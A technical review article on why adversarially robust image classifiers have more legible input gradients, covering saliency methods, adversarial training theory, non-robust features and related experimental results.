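# Do Interpretable Gradients Come from Robust Training or from the Explanation Method?

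## Input gradients, saliency maps and robust training

An input gradient is the derivative of a neural network's output with respect to each value of its input. For an image classifier, it contains one number for each colour channel of each pixel, giving the rate at which the output would change if that value rose slightly. Researchers have used input gradients for more than a decade to explain what a classifier responds to. In a standard model, trained only to predict well on its training data, the gradient usually looks like noise scattered over the image. In a robust model, trained so that small changes to the input have little effect on its output, the gradient often traces the object a person would point to. Researchers disagree about why, and the answer determines whether the noise in a standard model's gradient is information about the model or a defect of the explanation method.

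### From gradient to saliency map

A classifier computes one raw score, the logit, for every class it knows. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with the simplest case, a logit that is a linear function of the pixels: S(x) = w·x + b. There the size of a pixel's weight is its importance, and the gradient is just w. A deep network is far from linear, but near any particular image x₀ a linear function approximates it:

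S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + ∇S(x₀)·(x − x₀)

The weights of this local approximation are the input gradient at x₀, and a single backward pass through the network yields all of them.

A saliency map is an image showing how much importance an explanation method gives each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues made theirs by taking the absolute value of the gradient in each colour channel and keeping the largest of the three. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give a reason for dropping the sign. A dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one would have gradients of opposite sign, though the ball matters equally in both. They also recommend capping the most extreme values, at about the 99th percentile, because a few huge entries can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. So some of what a viewer sees comes from display choices rather than the network.

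The output being differentiated can be a logit or the training loss, and the two gradients behave differently. The *logit gradient* is the derivative of one class's raw score. The *loss gradient* is the derivative of the loss, the number that training pushes down, which for classifiers is usually the negative log of the probability given to the correct class. If fⱼ is the logit and pⱼ the probability of class j, the loss gradient for correct class i is

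∇ℓᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ ∇fⱼ − ∇fᵢ

so it compares the correct class with all the others. Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of its rivals fall, and they wanted a map of the one class alone.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. If c is a picture of a teapot, adding c·x to every logit adds the teapot to every logit gradient but leaves the probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient unchanged. Most work on explanation still uses logit gradients, but *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) treats the loss gradient as an explanation, on the grounds that it picks out the input features that affect the loss most.

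### Three modifications of the raw gradient

The simplest modification is **gradient times input**, which multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of the pixel:

xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. A pixel coded as zero therefore never shows up in the map. If black is 0, the map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows that pixel coding matters more generally. It compares two networks that compute the same function of handwritten digits, one taking brightness values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their raw gradients are identical, but their gradient-times-input maps differ.

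**Integrated Gradients** addresses another weakness, saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is the common network unit that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the whole output is due to x. Their remedy is to average the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ (for images, usually a black one) to the actual input, and multiply by the distance:

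(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so x correctly receives an attribution of 1. The attributions always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, the method needs between 20 and 300 gradient computations per image.

**SmoothGrad**, from Smilkov and colleagues, averages over a neighbourhood instead of a path. It adds random Gaussian noise to the image n times and takes the mean of the resulting gradients:

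(1/n) · Σₖ ∇S(x + gₖ), with each gₖ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps in their tests, and using more than about 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. All three methods change what the user computes from the network without changing the network itself.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, in the direction that most increases the network's error, so that the network misclassifies it but a person sees no relevant change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that linear behavior in high-dimensional spaces is enough to produce them.

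Suppose a linear classifier scores a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, using 10,000 weights that are each +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each pixel moves by only about two and a half of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. Each move adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so all 10,000 together add 1. An image that scored −0.5 ("not a cat") now scores +0.5 ("cat"). In general, the attack shifts the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixels, m is the average weight size and ε is the change to each pixel. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.01, a hundredth as much.

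The attacker needs to know only the sign of each weight, and the input gradient supplies it. For deep networks Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

For a linear model, this attack is exactly the worst case. On a logistic regression that classified handwritten 3s and 7s, it raised the error from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. It also works on deep networks, though perhaps not because they are linear around each input, as its inventors assumed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found significantly more non-linearity in the attack direction than in random directions. The 10,000-pixel sum, which is exact for linear models, is therefore only a rough guide to deep ones.

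Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective in the form that became standard:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the network's weights, (x, y) an image and its label, and δ the perturbation. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation within the allowed size that increases the loss most. In practice, this is done by taking repeated small steps along the sign of the loss gradient and projecting back inside the limit whenever a step exceeds it. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under this perturbation.

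The perturbation budget ε limits how much the attacker can change the input. At ε = 0 the objective is ordinary training. The effect of a given ε depends on the norm used to measure it. Under the maximum norm, which Mądry and colleagues used, every pixel can change by up to ε at once. Under the Euclidean norm, ε limits the length of the whole perturbation, so a large change in one pixel reduces how much the others can change. In the linear example, a budget of 0.01 can shift the score by 1 under the maximum norm, but by at most 0.01 under the Euclidean norm.

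Robust training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a maximum-norm ε of 0.1. Accuracy rose from 4.8% to 54.3% on attacked images but fell from 90.9% to 80.5% on clean ones.

Randomized smoothing is another route to robustness that recurs in the debate. It turns any existing classifier into a new one that returns the class the old one picks most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the input. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) describes a soft version, which averages the old classifier's scores over the noise. For the voting version, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no perturbation of Euclidean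 length below (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) can change the answer. Here p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top class and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

*Gradient-norm regularization* penalises the size of the input gradient during training. The network minimises L + λ‖∇ₓL‖², where L is the ordinary training loss and λ sets the penalty's strength. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun used this penalty in a 1992 paper to improve accuracy on new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) took the idea from that paper and, in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it as a defence against adversarial attacks.

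### Legible, faithful, stable

Calling a gradient "interpretable" can mean at least three things. A gradient is *legible* if people recognise relevant structure in it, a property often called "perceptual alignment" in the literature. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly identifies what the model's output depends on, regardless of how it looks. It is *stable* if it changes little when the input or the output changes little.

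The gradient of the logistic regression for 3s and 7s is its weight vector, which together with a constant is the entire model. No explanation could describe the model more accurately, but Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a human observer would not readily connect the sign pattern of the weights with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

With Guided Backpropagation, by contrast, the crispness comes from the explanation method. It computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, until no learned weights remained. The Guided Backpropagation maps did not change. They still outlined the bird in the photograph, much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. The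 raw gradient did change and so passed the test, but passing proves only that a map depends on the weights, a much weaker property than faithfulness.

Looking at saliency maps cannot settle whether they are faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. People rating explanations measure plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of a convincing but unfaithful explanation with a judge who reads one alongside a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and a counterexample to perfect faithfulness can always be found.

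It is harder to tell whether unstable explanations come from the model or the explanation method. One common test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe counts an explanation method as unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. But the raw gradient can fail this test while reporting each derivative correctly. Smilkov and colleagues followed the gradient at a single pixel along a path between two images that look the same to a person. The derivatives swung sharply even though the network classified every image on the path correctly. If the function itself is that jagged, a smooth map omits some of its behavior. Ross and Doshi-Velez object to smoothing methods for this reason, because the methods may hide a real sensitivity to background pixels that attackers exploit. The effect of adversarial training also depends on how stability is measured. Bhusal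 and colleagues found that it improved stability against changes in the input but often worsened stability relative to the output.

### The question and three answers

Why, then, is the input gradient so often legible in robust models and noisy in standard ones?

Ross and Doshi-Velez suspect that hard-to-read gradients come from the model rather than the explanation method. They think a standard network is over-sensitive to small changes in its input, and that training it to be less sensitive makes its gradients readable to people.

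Smilkov and colleagues suspect that the noise in saliency maps comes from both the explanation method and the architecture. In their view, the derivative at a single point picks up meaningless local fluctuations in a function built from ReLUs, so the noise may have little to do with how the network classifies.

Srinivas and Fleuret argue that a classifier's logits contain an implicit model of what the images in each class look like, and that the gradient is interpretable to the extent that this model fits the real distribution of images.

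## The case that robust training makes gradients legible

On this account, the noise in gradients comes from the model, and a different kind of training removes it. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggested that it may be "fundamentally hard for adversarially vulnerable models to be fully interpretable". Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues explained why in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Researchers choose perturbations for adversarial training that people would hardly notice. A network that keeps its loss low under all of them has learned to ignore changes that people also ignore, so whatever still changes its output should be visible to people. The choice of perturbations therefore builds an assumption about human vision into the network.

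### Pictures of the gradient

Tsipras and colleagues trained standard and robust networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet photo collection that groups animals into a few broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. They used a simple convolutional network for the digits and ResNets, a common type of deep image classifier, for the photographs. The perturbation budgets for photographs were tiny. On Restricted ImageNet, the maximum-norm budget was 0.005, which is little more than one grey level on a 256-level scale.

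They then plotted the loss gradient at each pixel, only rescaling the values and clipping extremes. The standard networks' gradients showed no coherent pattern, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features that a person would consider relevant. The researchers presented pictures as evidence, without human raters or a numerical score, and called the experiments exploratory.

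Their second test is more convincing. They started from a test image and took many small steps along the gradient to increase the loss. On Restricted ImageNet, they let the image move a Euclidean distance of up to 40, compared with 1 in training. With a standard network, the result looked like a noisy copy of the original. With a robust network, it took on features of another class and could often pass for a member of it. Turning one animal into another takes information about the second animal, which isn't in the photograph and must come from the network's weights. A gradient that traces edges, by contrast, might only be picking up edges already in the photograph, as an edge detector would.

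### Making images with a classifier

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adapted this test to generate images. They adversarially trained one ResNet-50 per dataset with default settings. To generate an image of a class, they fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of that class's training images and drew a starting image from it. Then they repeatedly followed the gradient that lowers the loss for the class, staying within a fixed distance of the starting image. With small changes, the same procedure filled holes in photographs, turned horses into zebras and turned hand-drawn sketches into realistic animals. The published samples were chosen at random.

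The robust classifier's images did better than those of BigGAN, a leading purpose-built image generator at the time, on one measure of quality and worse on another. The Inception Score rates images by how confidently a separate network classifies them and how varied they are. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259.0, above BigGAN's 233.1. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, they scored 36.0, worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to work on other networks too, so the scoring network was likely to be overconfident about them. The high Inception Score is therefore weak evidence that the images look right to people.

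Two details limit what we can learn about the classifier from the pictures. The ImageNet network was only 45% accurate, so a gradient can be legible even if the model is often wrong. And when the researchers trained classifiers on just horses and zebras under the maximum norm, they had trouble with backgrounds changing instead of the animals. They think an easy task lets a network classify images by their backgrounds. Robust training discourages reliance on faint patterns, but a grassy background is easy to see, so the network can still use it.

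All these networks had gone through adversarial training, so the effect might have been specific to it. Simran Kaur, Jeremy Cohen and Zachary Lipton repeated the experiments with randomized smoothing in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise. At each step of synthesising an image, they averaged the gradient of the target class's logit over 20 noisy copies of the image, with σ = 0.5. The images again resembled the target class, though a synthesised solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes. With σ = 1.00 the procedure tended to produce a single instance of the class, and with σ = 0.25 it scattered fragments around the picture. A larger σ also makes the classifier more robust, so robustness and legibility increased together.

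But SmoothGrad also averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, so the gradient of a network whose logits have been smoothed with noise is a SmoothGrad explanation of the unsmoothed network. The result is therefore also consistent with the view that the explanation method causes noisy gradients. The main experiment also trained the underlying network on noisy images and didn't separate the effect of that training from the effect of averaging. Kaur and colleagues wrote that the root cause of the link between robustness and legibility "remains unclear".

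### Penalising the gradient directly

Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised large input gradients during training. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, photographed house numbers (SVHN) and a set of letters called notMNIST. They compared the penalty with adversarial training and with distillation, a defence that retrains a network on its own softened output probabilities.

They also tested some of their results on people. They altered images of digits until each network classified them as a chosen wrong digit, then showed 30 such images to each of 11 subjects without revealing the original digit. The subjects named the digits they found most and second most plausible. If the network had learned what digits look like to people, the altered image should look like the chosen digit.

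| Training | MNIST: people chose the wrong digit too | MNIST: mistake reasonable | SVHN: people chose the wrong digit too | SVHN: mistake reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| Distillation | 0.0% | 23.5% | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% | 46.3% | 81.5% |

The gradient penalty did best in every column, but this was a small pilot. The penalised networks' mistakes were reasonable more often than the standard network's, with p-values of 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A mistake also counted as "reasonable" if the subject couldn't recognise any digit, so an attack that made the image unrecognisable could score well. The subjects judged altered images, not gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez judged the gradients by eye and found those of the penalised networks smoother and more intuitive, but said that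 they could make no quantitative claim.

Adversarial training helped much less by the same informal standard. They described the gradients of adversarially trained networks as only slightly more interpretable than those of a standard network. They did not include these networks in the human study, and said that a larger study would be needed to check this.

This fits poorly with the view that adversarial training makes gradients legible. The most likely explanation is that their adversarial training was weak. They used the one-step fast gradient sign method and averaged the loss on attacked images with the loss on clean ones, whereas Tsipras and colleagues trained against a multi-step attack. Both used a maximum-norm budget of 0.3 on MNIST, so budget size doesn't explain the difference there. But the networks differed, and neither group scored the gradients.

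*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) gives a fuller account of the experiments. When attackers could compute the gradient of the network they were attacking, accuracy fell faster for the penalised networks than for the adversarially trained ones, even though the penalised networks had clearer gradients. Ross suggests that the penalty makes gradients smaller but more informative, so an attacker has to change the image more, but the change also fools every other network because it moves the image towards the other class. When Ross and Doshi-Velez varied the strength of the penalty on SVHN, however, legibility tended to rise and fall with accuracy under attack. Robustness thus seems a decent guide to legibility within one training method but a poorer one between methods.

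### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

These experiments don't show what a standard network is responding to when its gradient looks like noise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that it is responding to real patterns in the data that people can't see. Standard training rewards the use of any pattern that predicts the label, so a faint texture is as useful as ears and a tail if it predicts "cat" equally well.

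They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is *robustly useful* if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second. It helps on ordinary images, and an attacker can reverse it.

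A toy problem from Tsipras and colleagues illustrates why a classifier would use such features. Suppose one input is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 inputs are almost pure noise, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.04 in the direction of the label. Each noisy input alone predicts the label barely better than chance. But their average has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99.99% of the time. A classifier that only has to be accurate should use the average. An attacker who shifts each noisy input by 0.08, less than a tenth of its standard deviation, turns the mean from 0.04 to −0.04 and makes this classifier wrong almost every time. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the first input and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

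Both classifiers are linear, so their gradients are just their weights. The accurate classifier's gradient is spread thinly over 10,000 inputs, while the robust classifier's is concentrated on one. The first gradient is harder to read, but it describes its classifier just as accurately. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar difference in linear classifiers trained to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to weakly predictive pixels, while robust training gave them none.

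Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea in deep networks by training on images whose labels looked wrong to people. They perturbed a photograph of a dog, for example, so slightly that a person would still see a dog, but enough that a standard network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network on the result and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

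| Training data | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most striking because every dog there has the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would consistently mislabel ordinary photographs. The result with random labels is slightly less clear-cut, because a small part of the accuracy could come from visible features that the perturbation shifted slightly, according to work by Gabriel Goh that Ilyas and colleagues cite.

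The perturbations came from following a standard network's input gradient, so patterns that look like noise contained enough information about the classes to train another network. This is the best evidence that at least some of the apparent noise in a standard gradient is signal. It doesn't show how much, since a perturbation could be mostly useless and still contain enough signal to learn from.

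They also ran the experiment in the other direction. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until its activations in a robust network's second-to-last layer matched those of the original. A new network given only standard training on these altered images was fairly accurate on both clean and attacked photographs. When they matched a standard network's activations instead, the new network was accurate on clean photographs but had almost no robustness. Vulnerability to attack therefore depends on which patterns the training data contain, and standard training can produce a robust model if the fragile patterns are missing.

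Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". Methods that force explanations to look sensible hide features that the model uses. On this view, the noisy gradient accurately reflects an illegible model, so only different training can help, not a better explanation method. They also prove a small supporting result for two Gaussian clouds of points separated by a linear boundary. In the worst case, a robust classifier's gradient is closer than a standard classifier's to the direction from one cloud's centre to the other's.

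The main objections concern what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, some of the apparent noise has a recognisable source, and a better explanation method might recover it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are really useful. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

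Some adversarial examples may not involve such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran has constructed examples from which a new network learns nothing that works on ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. A gradient that points towards a bug still describes the network correctly, but it doesn't reflect a hidden pattern in the data. The experiments with relabelled images show that standard networks use hidden patterns, but bugs could still account for much of the noise.

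### Face classifiers and the question of cause

The newest evidence comes from research on privacy. In a model inversion attack, someone with full access to a face-recognition network uses its gradient to steer an image generator towards the face of a person in the training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) compares 13 ways of training such networks, most of them defences against this attack. It plots the loss gradients for two people early and late in the attack. More robust networks generally had more recognisable gradients. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face in every case.

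The study also scores gradients numerically, which most of the earlier work did not. The alignment score is the length of the part of the gradient that lies along changes the face generator can make, divided by the gradient's full length. These are some of the results for a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, a dataset of 530 celebrities:

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack (maximum norm, ε = 0.0025) | Alignment score |
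|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ε = 0.01 | 92.8% | 89.1% | 0.420 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.031 | 89.1% | 84.8% | 0.393 |
| Negative label smoothing (makes the network overconfident) | 91.1% | 6.8% | 0.216 |
| Last-stage skip connection removed | 88.6% | 0.9% | 0.180 |
| No defence | 94.3% | 5.4% | 0.144 |
| MixUp (trains on blends of two images) | 97.1% | 0.0% | 0.077 |
| Anti-adversarial | 94.1% | 0.0% | 0.021 |

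The adversarially trained networks are far ahead, and the alignment score clearly doesn't just follow accuracy on clean images. But there are two exceptions to the link between robustness and legible gradients. The gradients of the network with negative label smoothing visibly traced eyes, nose and mouth in all four pictures, although it was barely more robust than the undefended network. The network without its last-stage skip connection, a shortcut that lets signals bypass layers, had a higher alignment score than the undefended network despite being less robust. Neither exception held for the same architecture on CelebA, a second set of celebrity faces, where both networks scored below the undefended one. The score is also only a stand-in for legibility to people, because it measures agreement with one face generator on faces that the attack produced.

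If researchers train the same architecture on the same data and change only the perturbation budget, any consistent difference between the gradients is an effect of that change. Tsipras and colleagues made this kind of comparison, and it supports the claim that adversarial training makes gradients more legible. But adversarial training changes the features a network uses, its accuracy and its sensitivity all at once, so the comparison can't show which effect of the training is responsible. It also can't show that robustness is necessary for legibility. The 13 face classifiers differ in many more ways, so the correlation among them is even weaker evidence about cause. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) observed that much research relied on robust networks being easier to understand, but treated this as a hypothesis awaiting confirmation.

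Training a network to be less robust provides a further test. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, invented the anti-adversarial training in the last row of the table. It rewards a network both for classifying clean images correctly and for being easy to fool, which drives it towards non-robust features. In their experiments with a ResNet-152 trained this way, an attacker could reconstruct the faces of 6.5% of people, down from 84%. Smith and colleagues then found that the gradients of such a network barely aligned with realistic changes to a face.

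The theory of non-robust features predicts this result, which comes from deliberately changing the training rather than from comparing defences that happen to differ. But anti-adversarial training also makes the output change abruptly over tiny distances, which could make the gradient unreadable whatever features the network had learned. On FaceScrub, changing each pixel by at most 0.00001 cut the network's accuracy from 94.1% to 11.9%.

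## How adversarial training changes the gradient

Adversarial training has the opposite effect to anti-adversarial training, and a short calculation shows what it does to the gradient. Write g for the loss gradient at an image x. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

Under the maximum norm, the fast gradient sign method makes g·δ as large as possible. Pixel i then adds ε·|gᵢ| to the loss, and the total is

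max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of g·δ = ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁

Substituting this into the adversarial training objective gives

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁ ]

To first order, then, adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

The penalty depends on how the attacker is limited. *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers* (Helland and VanHoudnos, 2021) gives the general rule. If the p-norm of the perturbation is limited to ε, the penalty is ε times the q-norm of the gradient, where the q-norm is the dual of the p-norm (1/p + 1/q = 1). *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) extends the rule to attackers who are penalized for large perturbations instead of facing a fixed limit.

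| Limit on the attacker | Best attack | Penalty on the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel changes by at most ε | Change every pixel by ε | ε × sum of absolute entries |
| Euclidean length of the perturbation is at most ε | Move along the gradient | ε × Euclidean length |
| Absolute changes add up to at most ε | Change only the most sensitive pixel | ε × largest absolute entry |
| Change within each patch has Euclidean length at most ε | Move each patch along its own gradient | ε × sum of the patches' Euclidean lengths |
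| No limit, but a cost of ‖δ‖²/4λ | Move along the gradient by 2λ times its length | λ × squared Euclidean length |

The last row is the gradient penalty that Ross and Doshi-Velez used, so to first order, their method and adversarial training belong to the same family.

The linear approximation can be inaccurate. Gong and colleagues bound its error by s·r²/2, where r is the Euclidean length of the perturbation and s is the maximum rate at which the loss gradient changes with distance. Even when each pixel changes only slightly, r can be large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255, a common limit, gives a length of about 1.7. The bound is therefore useful only if the gradient changes slowly, and in a standard network it changes quickly.

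The penalty also applies to the loss gradient, not to the logit gradient that most saliency maps show. Adding the same pattern, such as Srinivas and Fleuret's teapot, to every logit gradient would leave the penalty unchanged, so the calculation alone doesn't guarantee that the logit map will be clean.

### One pixel or a hundred

Suppose a linear classifier can base its score on either of two patterns. One is a single pixel with value 1 and weight 1. The other is 100 pixels, each with value 0.1 and weight 0.1. Both give a score of 1, and both sets of weights have a Euclidean length of 1, so ordinary training favors neither pattern, even with weight decay, which penalizes squared weights.

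| | One pixel | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 10 |
| Score after changing each pixel by 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Score after an attack of Euclidean length 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Logistic loss before the attack | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Logistic loss after changing each pixel by 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The maximum-norm attack removes a tenth of the single pixel's score and all of the 100 pixels' score, so training against it favours the single pixel. The Euclidean attack removes the same amount from both. For the maximum-norm attack, the first-order formula predicts a loss of 0.34 for the single pixel and 0.58 for the 100 pixels. The second figure is too low because the logistic loss gets steeper as the score falls.

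Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out the exact loss for such linear models and used it to explain which weights shrink during training. They define the strength of feature i as aᵢ = E[y·xᵢ], its average value in the direction of the label y. For a single feature that is independent of the others once the label is known, and whose weight has the right sign, their theorem implies that in an average training step

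growth of |wᵢ| ≤ c·(aᵢ − ε)

where c is never negative and depends on the slope of the loss. A feature weaker than ε therefore loses weight. At ε = 0, which is ordinary training, the bound lets even a very weak feature gain weight.

This explains what happens in the toy problem from Tsipras and colleagues. The 10,000 noisy inputs each have a strength of 0.04, below the attacker's budget of 0.08, so their weights shrink. The one reliable input matches the label 95% of the time, so its strength is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, far above the budget.

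Chalasani and colleagues then tested whether explanations become sparser in practice. They measured the sparsity of Integrated Gradients explanations with the Gini index, which is 0 when all entries are equally large and approaches 1 when a few dominate. They compared adversarial training with an ℓ₁ penalty, the standard way to make weights sparse, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Gains in sparsity are relative to ordinary training.

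| Dataset | Adversarial training: Gini gain | Accuracy lost (points) | ℓ₁ weight penalty: Gini gain | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom (tabular) | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase (tabular) | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

The two methods do about equally well on the tabular data, where the models are linear and the gradient is the weight vector multiplied by a number. On images, where the networks are deep, only adversarial training has much effect. The first-order formula predicts this because its penalty is on the gradient, and sparse weights don't imply a sparse gradient in a deep network.

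### A theorem for networks with a hidden layer

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, take the theory beyond linear models. They study two-layer ReLU networks, which have one hidden layer, on problems with two classes labelled 0 and 1. The networks minimise

average loss + ε·V + λ·W

W is half the sum of the squared weights. V measures how far an attacker can push the output f in the wrong direction, which is up for class 0 and down for class 1. It is the largest such change within distance ε of each training example, divided by ε and averaged over the examples. Without W, this objective is exactly adversarial training for certain loss functions and closely related to it for others.

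The theorem describes what happens as the number of training examples n and the number of hidden units m go to infinity while ε and λ go to zero. The budget ε has to shrink slowly, so that log(n)^(3/2)/(ε√n) and 1/(ε√m) both vanish, and λ/ε has to approach a positive constant α. One schedule that works is m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3). The trained networks, or at least a subsequence of them, then converge to a function that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such functions, minimises

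∫ ‖∇f(x)‖₁ dμ(x) + α·[f]

Here μ is the data distribution, and [f], the Barron semi-norm, is the smallest W with which an unlimited number of hidden units could compute f. For a linear classifier the expression is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, which is 1 + α for the single pixel and 10 + α for the hundred pixels. In the limit, adversarial training therefore favours classifiers with small, sparse gradients over equally good classifiers without them.

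The tie-breaker matters only when several functions minimise the expected loss equally well, and the theorem's assumptions rule out many such ties. Lunk and colleagues assume that the data have positive density everywhere in the input domain. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and one that the theorem covers, is strictly convex in the output. Together, these conditions allow only one function to minimise the expected loss. The networks then have the same limit whichever norm constrains the attacker, so the theorem can't explain sparsity in this case. It is more informative for losses such as |f(x) − y|, which leave f undetermined wherever both labels are equally likely. Real photographs also occupy only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values, so many classifiers agree on all of them and differ elsewhere. The density assumption excludes these ties, which would be the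 interesting ones.

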